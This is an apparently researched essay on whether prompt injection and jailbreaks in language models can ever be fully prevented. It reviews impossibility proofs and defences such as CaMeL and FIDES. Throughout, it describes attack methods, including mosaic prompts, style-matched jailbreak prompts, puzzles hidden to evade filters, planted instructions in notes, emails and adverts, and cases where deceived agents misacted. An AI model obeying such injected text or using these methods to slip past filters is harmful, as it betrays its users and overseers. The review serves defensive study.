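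Asking people to define harm does not remove the difficulty, because they disagree and the answer depends on context. An explanation of how a poison works may suit a toxicology student but not someone who has just described a plan to kill a relative. Schwinn and colleagues point out that some tests count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although the developers of some models never tried to prevent it.

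A proof must also specify which inputs it covers. For an image classifier, it makes sense to limit how far an attacker may move from the original image, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the correct answer and so is not an attack. A jailbreak has no original to measure from, and the model should withhold the dangerous answer whatever the user types. Rando and colleagues conclude that no meaningful limit on the prompts exists, so a proof would have to cover all of them.

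Schwinn and colleagues recommend studying particular harms separately, with criteria that researchers can measure. This is feasible for some harms. For example, a program can test whether ransomware encrypts the files on a test computer, which gives "working ransomware" a fairly exact meaning. Verifying that a model never produces working ransomware would still require a proof over every prompt, for a network far larger than any in the contest. That proof also wouldn't cover partial help, such as correcting one faulty line in an attacker's own program, where the harm depends on what the attacker already has.

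## Arguments that a complete defence is impossible

Nobody can yet prove that a language model will resist every attack, and some researchers argue that nobody ever will. An impossibility proof would be powerful evidence, because it would also cover defences that nobody has invented yet. But such a proof applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, and a defender may be able to build a system that doesn't meet them.

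### One stream of tokens

David C's argument for the NCSC runs as follows:

1. Engineers can eliminate SQL injection because databases process instructions and data differently.
2. A language model has no such difference built in. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next.
3. Engineers will therefore probably never eliminate prompt injection in the same way.

David C gives the conclusion only "a good chance" of being right. He compares a language model to a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its privileges. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

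Developers tag the parts of a prompt to show whether text comes from the user, a tool or the model itself. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested how much these tags influence a model. The researchers put identical passages of web text inside five different tags and used the results to build probes that estimate, from a model's internal state, which source it attributes a passage to. Writing style and tags affected the same internal features, and style had the stronger effect when the two conflicted. An injection written like a user's request could therefore gain a user's authority despite its tag.

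This supports the second premise for current models, but designers can change how models work. *StruQ* (2024) modelled its defence on parameterised queries. A program separates instructions from data with reserved tokens, which it strips from the data so that attackers can't forge them. Training also teaches the model to ignore instructions in the data. Known handwritten attacks almost never worked against this defence. However, *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that gradient attacks succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded every time. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) notes that the early tests relied mainly on a single injected instruction, "Print exactly Hacked!"

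*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) went further and marked every token. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is normally the same wherever the token appears. ASIDE splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The surrounding software labels which tokens are data, so an attacker who controls only an email can't avoid the rotation.

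The team then trained the models on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one standard benchmark and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on another. Attacks designed against ASIDE would probably succeed more often.

ASIDE disproves the claim, made in an essay quoted by Willison (2025), that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". It doesn't disprove David C's conclusion, because the model's response to the mark is still learned, even though the mark itself is reliable. A value supplied to a database cannot become a command, whereas in ASIDE data and instructions still mix in the later layers, as they must for the model to summarise an email when asked. The method also needs software to identify which text is data, which is easy in an email program but harder in a general chatbot, where a user may paste in a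 letter and a question together.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) turns reasoning like David C's into a theorem. It argues that a model can't reliably recover where a token came from if all tokens share one set of embeddings, that untrusted text influences the calculations that control the model's behaviour, and that no finite training set covers every way to phrase an instruction. ASIDE removes only the first of these obstacles. The theorem covers only models without an enforced separation between instructions and data, and the paper urges designers to build one. It therefore explains why current models are vulnerable but doesn't show that all future models must be.

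### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion about jailbreaks without relying on how a model represents its input. They proved that if training makes a behaviour rare but doesn't remove it, some prompt will bring it out. The proof makes three assumptions:

1. The model is a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a weight α greater than zero, and a well-behaved one.
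2. The bad component behaves badly on average after any prompt.
3. The components write differently enough to tell apart. On text from the bad component, each new sentence favours that component by at least β on average, measured as the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities.

The proof works like identifying an author. Suppose a text comes from one of two writers, and one of them is initially very unlikely. Each sentence in the unlikely writer's style multiplies the odds in that writer's favour by about e^β, so a few such sentences outweigh the initial doubt. A model that continues a text shifts weight between its components in the same way. An attacker can therefore write a prompt in the bad component's style, and the number of sentences needed is at most

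(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

where ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to the bad component's. If α is one in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.01, three sentences are enough. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds less than one sentence, because the length depends on the logarithm of α. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds equally little.

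Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. They could not extract a bad component from the model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and fed the copy's sentences to the original. The original became disagreeable after about three sentences, as the theory predicted.

The first two assumptions are stronger than they look. If a model's chance of writing a bad sentence stayed at one in a million whatever came before, a run of n bad sentences would have probability 10^(−6n). A persistently bad component would produce such runs far more often, so the model could not contain that component for any fixed α, however small, once the runs were long enough. The theorem therefore covers only models that tend to continue in the manner of the text they are given. Current models do this, and must do so to learn from examples in a prompt. Developers might still be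 able to train a model not to do it for particular harmful behaviours.

Wolf and colleagues' theorem covers a model with fixed weights and no other safeguards. They recommend adjusting the model's internal state while it runs, which their analysis leaves out. A separate filter might also detect the attack, since the prompt in the proof consists of several sentences of the behaviour the developer wants to prevent.

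### Harmful text in code or in pieces

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a filter on a model's output can't work. They assume that the model can apply any code the user describes, that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it, and that the filter doesn't know which codes the user has. Any harmless text could then be a forbidden text in code, so the filter must block everything or nothing.

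The proof allows any code, including one in which "yes" stands for a complete bomb recipe. A user with that codebook already has the recipe, so they learn nothing from the model. The practical danger comes from codes that are short to describe, such as encryption with a key the user supplies. A filter that also reads the user's request could detect and block a request for encryption. Glukhov and colleagues reply that the request may contain a program, and that running a program may be the only general way to learn what it does.

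Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them. For example, a criminal who wants to record other people's typing could request a program that saves keystrokes to a file, a program that sends a file over the internet, and an email that asks someone to install some software. Each request has legitimate uses, so no filter that judges conversations separately can stop this without also refusing many honest users. If the developer never trained the model to refuse any of the pieces, the attack isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense, so a developer could eliminate jailbreaks and still help this criminal. Glukhov and colleagues suggest controlling access and monitoring users, which can make such misuse harder but can't rule it out.

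*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter running much faster than the model can't distinguish some harmful prompts from innocent ones. The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can lock quickly but that takes a set amount of computation to open. An innocent prompt has many natural wordings, and an attacker can hide a puzzle in the choice among them. The model opens the puzzle and carries out the harmful request inside.

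The theorem proves that there is some model for which no such filter works. Ball and colleagues had to invent a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues have the same limitation. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real, as when a thief in 2016 took more than $60 million from an Ethereum program through a flaw that experts had considered theoretical. This is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, but it isn't evidence that current models have the weakness.

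A defender can avoid the theorem by using a filter as powerful as the model, or one that reads the model's internal calculations. Ball and colleagues object that such a powerful filter must itself be trustworthy, and that a developer who had one could use it instead of the model. A defender might also destroy a hidden puzzle by rewording each prompt. Ball and colleagues proved that this defence fails if the hidden message can survive the rewording, but nobody has a method of hiding messages so that they provably survive every rewording that keeps the meaning.

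They also proved versions that defeat much slower filters, but these require the model to have a secret key, either shared with the attacker or matching a public key the attacker uses. A commenter on Schneier's July 2026 post similarly argued that two parties who share information can always hide messages from a third. In an ordinary prompt injection, the attacker and the model share no secret.

### Hardness assumptions

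Ball and colleagues' theorems depend on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard to compute. The standard time-lock puzzle requires the solver to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. Anyone who can find the primes can skip most of the work, so a fast way to factor large numbers would break the puzzle. Rumours circulated in November 2026 that OpenAI or Anthropic had such a method, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation.

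None of the theorems above depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which an OpenAI model refuted in October 2026. ETH held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Wolf and colleagues and Glukhov and colleagues make no assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. Ball and colleagues assume that time-lock puzzles, one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) or public-key encryption exist.

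The new algorithm doesn't threaten those assumptions either. Its running time still grows faster than any polynomial. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it also provides nothing new for other hard problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route.

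Cryptographic assumptions can fail, however. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a quantum algorithm, found by AI at Anthropic, for the structured lattice problems behind some of the main encryption schemes meant to resist quantum computers. The algorithm is currently too slow to use, and Ball and colleagues need only some secure form of public-key encryption, not these schemes in particular. Fortnow notes that the consequences people derived from ETH may still be true even though ETH is false. Similarly, if time-lock puzzles turned out not to exist, Ball and colleagues' main proof would fail, but that would not give anyone a working filter.

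### Adversarial examples and geometry

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved, without any hardness assumption, that some kinds of data leave every image classifier vulnerable. The proof starts from the fact that nearly all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any boundary that divides it in half. For example, on a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, less than three millionths of the surface lies more than 0.05 away from any given half.

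When expanded by the same distance, any region covering half the sphere grows at least as much as a hemisphere, by a theorem known as an isoperimetric inequality. Suppose a classifier labels no more than half the sphere "cat". The other labels then cover at least half, so almost every point labelled "cat" is within 0.05 of a point with a different label. This is true whatever the shape of the boundary between the labels, so no training method can help.

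Images fit better in a cube, where each colour value is a coordinate between 0 and 1. Shafahi and colleagues proved that a random image from a class covering at most half the cube is either already mislabelled or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U measures how concentrated the class is. It equals 1 if the images are spread evenly over the cube and increases as they cluster in a smaller part of it. With U equal to 1, the formula gives 99.97 per cent at a distance of 1. The cube for an image of 224 by 224 pixels measures about 388 from corner to corner, so a distance of 1 is a tiny change.

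Real photographs are far from evenly spread, since an image with random colour values looks like static. If the photographs in a class used only the darker half of the range for every colour value, U would be at least 2^150,528, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 129, a third of the way across the cube. Real photographs have much more structure than that. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data, not the number of dimensions, is the main cause of vulnerability.

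Human vision is another reason to doubt that the theorem covers photographs. The proof applies to any way of labelling images, including a person's. If photographs were spread widely enough for the theorem to apply, people would also misread most of them after a change of this size, but people don't appear to do so.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) avoids the problem of concentration by adding random noise to the images. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the classifier mislabels 1 per cent of the noisy copies of an image. The noise typically moves a 224-pixel image a distance of about 39, but the isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of a mislabelled one. For most copies to be at least 1 away from any error, the classifier could mislabel no more than about one copy in 10^23.

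This result shows what robustness requires but does not prove that the requirement is impossible to meet. It also helps explain why the requirement is so strict, because a classifier that looks nearly perfect in random tests can still have errors close to almost every input.

### What a strict checker would refuse

Glukhov and colleagues also rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can examine every other program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter therefore can't recognise all malware without ever making a mistake. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but deciding such questions is still very hard in practice.

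Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it allows one that rejects every unsafe program along with some safe ones. Rust's compiler works this way, so it can guarantee memory safety if the libraries a program uses are sound.

An AI system could be cautious in the same way. Glukhov and colleagues consider a model that may give only answers from an approved list. A bank's chatbot with 500 approved replies can't write ransomware, whatever a user types, but it can't draft a letter of complaint either. A general assistant could stop encoded answers only by refusing to produce anything it couldn't show to be plain text, which would exclude most files. It could stop the keystroke recorder only by refusing to write programs that send files. An assistant that rejected every document containing a possible instruction would reject a CV that asks the employer to call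 after six.

A refusal by Rust's compiler causes much less trouble than a refusal by an AI assistant. The programmer learns of the problem before anyone uses the program and can usually rewrite the code so that the compiler accepts it. Someone whose assistant refuses to summarise a stranger's email can't ask the stranger to rewrite it. Android's programmers also need unsafe blocks for only about 4 per cent of their Rust code. Nobody has found rules for a general assistant that accept 96 per cent of ordinary requests and provably exclude every harmful one, though Rice's theorem doesn't show that such rules are impossible.

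*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a similar trade-off exists for programs that rewrite prompts before a model receives them. Such a program can't make every output safe if it leaves all safe prompts unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly. For example, prompts might be scored for danger from 0 to 1, with only those below 0.5 counted as safe. If the program leaves every safe prompt unchanged and its changes increase only gradually, it must also leave a prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt doesn't count as safe. A defender can avoid this limit by altering some safe prompts, such as those above 0.4, or by blocking prompts abruptly, as an ordinary filter does. The theorem doesn't cover changes to the model itself.

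### Whether prevention is impossible in general

Schneier wrote in July 2026 that "we know" prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case. The published theorems cover only models with particular architectures, filters weaker than the model, and rewriting programs of a certain kind, so they don't prove his general claim. A reader who objected to Schneier's post accepted that it may always be possible to confuse current models, but thought that other architectures could avoid the problem.

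Schneier has himself suggested that a complete defence may be possible. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) predicted that a researcher would someday "figure out how to separate the data and control paths". In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) wrote that resistance "requires fundamental advances in AI science", which implies that such advances could make it possible. The evidence supports a narrower claim than impossibility, which is that nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection in a general-purpose assistant built on current models.

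A simpler argument supports Schneier for some tasks, regardless of architecture. Suppose a company tells its assistant to pay suppliers and to update their bank details when they write in. A supplier sends a new account number. A fraudster could send the same message with a different number, and nothing in either number shows who owns the account. An assistant that judges by the text alone has to accept both messages or reject both. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not help, because the company wants the assistant to act on what suppliers write.

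Some people would call this fraud rather than prompt injection, and a human clerk could fall for it too. Clerks usually guard against it by phoning the supplier on a number already on file, and the company could require the same check before its assistant changes any account.

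## Limiting what a deceived model can do

A phone call to a number already on file protects a company even if a fraudster deceives its AI assistant. Some researchers design whole agents on this principle. They assume that text will sometimes deceive the model, and they use ordinary code to limit what a deceived model can do.

The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It extends Willison's 2023 proposal for an agent in which one model reads untrusted text and only a second model, which never reads that text, can act.

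### How CaMeL sends a document

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes the main example used by CaMeL's designers. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. Anyone who can edit the notes can try to hijack the task.

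The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, which in simplified form might look like this:

```python
notes = get_latest_meeting_notes()
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes)
title = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Here `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model, which reads the notes but has no tools. Its answers go into variables whose contents the privileged model never receives. If the notes contain an instruction to delete the user's files, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything.

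The quarantined model can still return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the plan would then send the document to the attacker. Willison's original proposal had this weakness. CaMeL addresses it in the interpreter, the program that runs the plan. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Values derived from other values inherit their tags, so `address` is tagged as coming from the notes.

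Before running a tool, the interpreter applies a policy, a short function that checks the tool's arguments and their tags. An email policy might require that the recipient already have permission to read the document. If Bob has permission, the interpreter sends the email. If the notes supplied an attacker's address, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

### What the design guarantees

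CaMeL offers two guarantees. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the first as confining the agent to a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text may determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a new step. The second is that every tool call satisfies the policies.

Both guarantees hold for any text an attacker writes, however easily the models are deceived. They depend on the assumptions that the user's request is trustworthy, that the tags and policies are right, and that the interpreter works correctly. A user who pastes an attacker's text into the request breaks the first assumption.

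*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) estimates how much each guarantee contributes, using AgentDojo's banking suite, which pairs each of 16 tasks with each of nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool that a sensible plan would never use, so fixing the plan in advance is normally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan may already include every tool the attack needs, so only a policy can reliably prevent the harm.

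Fixing the plan in advance is not enough if the plan lets untrusted data determine which tools are called. In one task, the agent is asked to read a file and follow its instructions. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs without policies, the privileged model wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named, and the attack succeeded.

Garby and colleagues also found faults in CaMeL's interpreter. When an untrusted value was inserted into a longer string, the interpreter treated the result as trusted, a mistake similar to the one behind SQL injection. The interpreter also marked a variable as secret when secret data caused it to change, but not when secret data caused it to stay the same, so a plan could reveal whether a bank balance was above some amount. This leak would be hard to exploit, because the attacker would need the plan to contain suitable code, and the privileged model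 writes the plan without seeing the attacker's text.

Developers can repair such faults, and a proof can rule them out. Garby and colleagues built an agent in a small language they designed and used the proof checker Lean to verify that it tracks secret and untrusted data correctly. The full guarantee applies only to plans that never exempt untrusted data from the rules.

### Harm that the rules allow

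An attacker can do damage without adding a step or breaking a policy. If the user asks for a summary of recent emails, a malicious email can make the summary false or empty. In the example with Bob, someone who changes the document's title in the notes could make the agent send Bob a different document that he is also allowed to read.

Payments show how hard it is to write a good policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested an agent that could pay only people whom the user had named or had paid before. No payment reached the attacker's account in 288 attacked runs, but in eight of them the agent made the payment the attacker had requested and sent it to a payee the policy allowed. The policy also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

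Policies can also contain mistakes. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn companies' written rules into code. One rule required authenticating the customer before any action, and the resulting code blocked the two tools that perform authentication. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the draft rules for an airline and 13 per cent of those for a shop. An error that blocks everything is easy to notice, but a rule can also be too weak. In another test, a rule that was weaker than the written version let an attacker add a calendar entry.

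*SPA* (2026) points out that when each tool has its own policy, the guarantee depends on every policy being correct and complete. Some rules also don't fit this format. A CaMeL policy examines one tool call at a time, so, as Nikolaou and colleagues note, it cannot naturally require an agent to close or escalate a security incident before finishing.

Asking the user for approval is a weak substitute for a good policy. The CaMeL paper warns that frequent requests tire people out, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Partly for these reasons, the CaMeL paper says that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved".

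### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs, so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to do this:

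| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't act on what it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads untrusted text | An attacker can still change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can still cause a wrong answer about itself |
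| Dual model | One model acts and the other reads | An attacker can change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | An attacker can change values, and the model must foresee every step |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The reply can't draw on details of the request |

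The recruiter with the CVs could use map-reduce. A candidate's hidden text would then not affect how the model judged other candidates, but it could still get that candidate an interview. The pattern limits the damage to one wrong decision, which may be acceptable if a person conducts the interview.

### Microsoft's FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model must plan the whole task in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which instead lets the model choose one step at a time. FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

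The model may open the variable, but the whole conversation then counts as untrusted, and the policies block consequential actions. Using a quarantined model can avoid this restriction. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any new email contains a meeting request. The quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. A policy can accept that answer as safe enough to act on because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one bit, although the attacker can still make the answer wrong.

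FIDES controls where an agent sends data, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. If an agent emails a doctor only when a test result is bad, anyone who sees that it sent an email learns that the result was bad. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block too many useful actions.

They tested FIDES on the benchmark that *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, they counted 152 genuine successful attacks on an undefended agent, 21 on FIDES without policies and none on FIDES with them. These are the shares of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking:

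| Type of task | No defence | FIDES with policies | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The losses have two causes. In banking, many tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policies are meant to prevent. Few travel tasks are like that, but GPT-4o failed many travel tasks because it handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks. Better models can remove the losses caused by mishandling variables, but not those caused by the policies.

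### What CaMeL costs

In its headline result, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes these figures to tests with OpenAI's o3 and reports that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The drop in task completion depends heavily on the model. According to Yu and colleagues, it ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across the six configurations in the main test by CaMeL's designers.

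Other researchers have measured larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks with two newer models. CaMeL completed 67 and 71 per cent of them without policies, but only 37.5 per cent with policies, whichever model it used. These percentages are imprecise because there are only 16 banking tasks, but the drop is large.

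Much of the remaining loss in usefulness depends on how capable the model is. *CapLite* (2026) describes a small model that made 30 calls under CaMeL without running any tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks that require several agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

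The design also limits which tasks the agent can do. *From Models to Services* (2026) explains that such systems cannot express a task whose steps must depend on untrusted data. Garby and colleagues' own agent allows exceptions, in which the plan specifies in advance that a particular file will be trusted. With one model, this raised the completion rate on banking tasks from 62.5 to 75 per cent. Across three models, attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file.

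### Agents that use a screen or a command line

CaMeL works best when each tool has a clear purpose, such as sending an email. An agent that operates a computer through its screen mostly clicks on locations, and the same action can close a window or make a purchase. The privileged model also can't view the screen, so its plan has to account in advance for whatever might appear.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, showed that this is possible. Their plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with five and four for AgentDojo. They report keeping up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance. That figure comes from 62 of 109 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it counts a task as completed if any of five attempts worked. The agent completed 31 tasks, or 28 per cent, on the first attempt, which is the more relevant figure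 for a user who needs something done once, such as booking a hotel.

Attackers could still steer this agent without adding a step to its plan. Most plans for using a website include closing the cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's site. They tried two defenses, comparing the picture of the page with its code and using a second model to check each click, but attacks got past both. A policy to block such clicks would be hard to write because the interpreter receives only a click's coordinates.

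This version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A similar version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sends the whole history to the planning model at every step.

Coding agents have a similar problem with the command line, where one command can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's central idea into a filter on shell commands and found that the filter barely changed the attack success rate. The adaptation left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model, so the result doesn't refute CaMeL, but it suggests that developers can't get CaMeL's benefit by adding a filter to an existing agent.

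Coding agents already in use rely on simpler limits. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists approval modes, sets of permitted commands, and sandboxes, which restrict the files and networks an agent can reach. A sandbox with no network access stops an agent from sending stolen files anywhere, whatever it has read, but it also stops the agent from downloading software packages the programmer needs.

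### The comparison with parameterised queries

Narisetty and colleagues argue that engineers solved SQL injection by changing the structure of programs, not by getting better at recognising attacks, and that agents need the same kind of change. CaMeL's fixed plan resembles a parameterised query. In both cases, trusted text determines the steps before untrusted data arrives, and the guarantee covers every input.

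Developers can also undo both protections in the same way, by letting untrusted data back into the instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send Julie a summary of some job applications. The first agent fetched the applications from a database, where an attacker had planted an instruction. The second put the summary into a message to the third, which treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the data to the attacker. Each agent had followed its own rules. A stored procedure that builds a new query by joining strings fails for the same reason, and the repair is similar. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the agents separate fields for instructions and data, and had the interpreter keep untrusted values out of the instructions.

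No attack on the repaired system succeeded in 949 test cases per model. But none succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.5 either, so the result adds little evidence that the defence helps the newest models. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested such designs mostly against fixed lists of attacks, the method that had made twelve earlier defences look strong. The warning matters most for policies and for interpreters without a proof. The argument that untrusted text can't add a step to the plan doesn't depend on test results.

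The comparison is weaker for what happens to the data afterwards. A database only compares a visitor's text with stored names, whereas CaMeL's quarantined model interprets the text and may be deceived by it. CaMeL's policies also cover harder decisions than the access checks that websites add to parameterised queries. A bank can require customers to log in before they see an account, but an agent's policy may have to determine whether to accept a supplier's new account number.

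Parameterised queries also place almost no burden on developers, since nearly every useful query still works, whereas CaMeL makes some useful tasks impossible. CaMeL protects an agent's choice of steps roughly as parameterised queries protect the structure of a command, but it doesn't eliminate prompt injection as a whole. An attacker can still corrupt what the agent tells its user, or exploit any action that the plan and the policies allow.

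### Why this does not stop jailbreaks

CaMeL separates the user's instructions, which it treats as trusted, from all other text, which it treats as untrusted. This separation doesn't help against jailbreaks, because the attack is in the user's own instructions.

Narisetty and colleagues distinguish an agent that does something harmful, a failure of authorisation, from a chatbot that says something harmful, a failure of content. An interpreter can block a payment by checking where the account number came from. But if a chatbot explains how to make a poison, there is no later action to block, and the origin of the words doesn't show whether they are dangerous. The system would have to judge the text itself, usually with another learned filter. For this reason, Yu and colleagues exclude rules about what an agent may say from their system.

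Prompt injections that only aim to change the agent's words get past limits on actions in the same way. *CapLite* describes a hotel review containing an instruction to put a certain sentence in the agent's answer. The defence tested in the paper limits the agent's actions, so it doesn't block an attack that requires none.

Limits on actions help when a jailbroken agent would cause the harm itself. An agent without network access can't break into a company's servers, whoever asks it to. But if the agent writes the attack program and shows it to the user, the user can run it on another computer.

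## Whether a low enough failure rate could count as solved

Limits on what an agent can do still leave some attacks possible, and nobody has proved that a learned defence stops them. Some people who work on security would accept this under an acceptable-risk standard, which counts a defence as good enough once the remaining harm is small compared with the product's benefits. By that standard, a developer could call prompt injection solved in practice without ruling it out.

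### The case for accepting some failures

People rely on many imperfect defences. A front-door lock won't stop a skilled burglar, but it keeps the expected harm low enough for most households. Expected harm is the number of attacks, multiplied by the share that succeed, multiplied by the average loss per success. A defender can lower it by reducing any of these, and doesn't need to bring the success rate to zero.

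Someone who guesses a 128-bit AES key at random has one chance in 2^128 of being right, and cryptographers don't count this against the cipher. If that failure rate is acceptable for AES, it seems arbitrary to demand a failure rate of zero from a language model.

Companies employ people even though people are also easy to deceive. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection with scams and social engineering, and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company aims to make attacks more expensive, until users can trust its browser agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. The agent fell short of that standard in one internal test, when a planted email made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for.

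OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects that some customers will deceive the worker, so its software caps the refunds and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human worker would need in the same job, then applying them to the agent.

The best evidence for this position is that Anthropic's action classifier stopped a clearly dangerous command far more often than the company's paid testers did. An imperfect classifier may well reduce harm if the alternative is a person who approves almost everything.

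The Decoder objected to OpenAI's comparison, arguing that people can learn to recognise scams, whereas only the vendor can repair a model. The difference is smaller than that, because developers do train models to resist injections. But The Decoder is right that the responsibility lies with the vendor, since a user can do little about a weakness in the model.

The comparison also leaves out how alike copies of a model are. A lie that fools one clerk may not fool the next, but Anthropic warns that a single injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. An attacker can also practice on a private copy of the agent, which is hard to do with a particular clerk.

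Anthropic's statements about residual risk are cautious. When the company introduced new safeguards for its browser extension, 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded against the best model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic wrote that even a 1 per cent rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that it was not claiming to have solved the problem. The system card for Opus 5 describes the remaining risk of catastrophe from chemical and biological misuse as "low but still not negligible". Anthropic released both models, so it evidently considers some risk acceptable, but neither statement gives a rate that would be low enough.

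### Why banks and email providers talk about control

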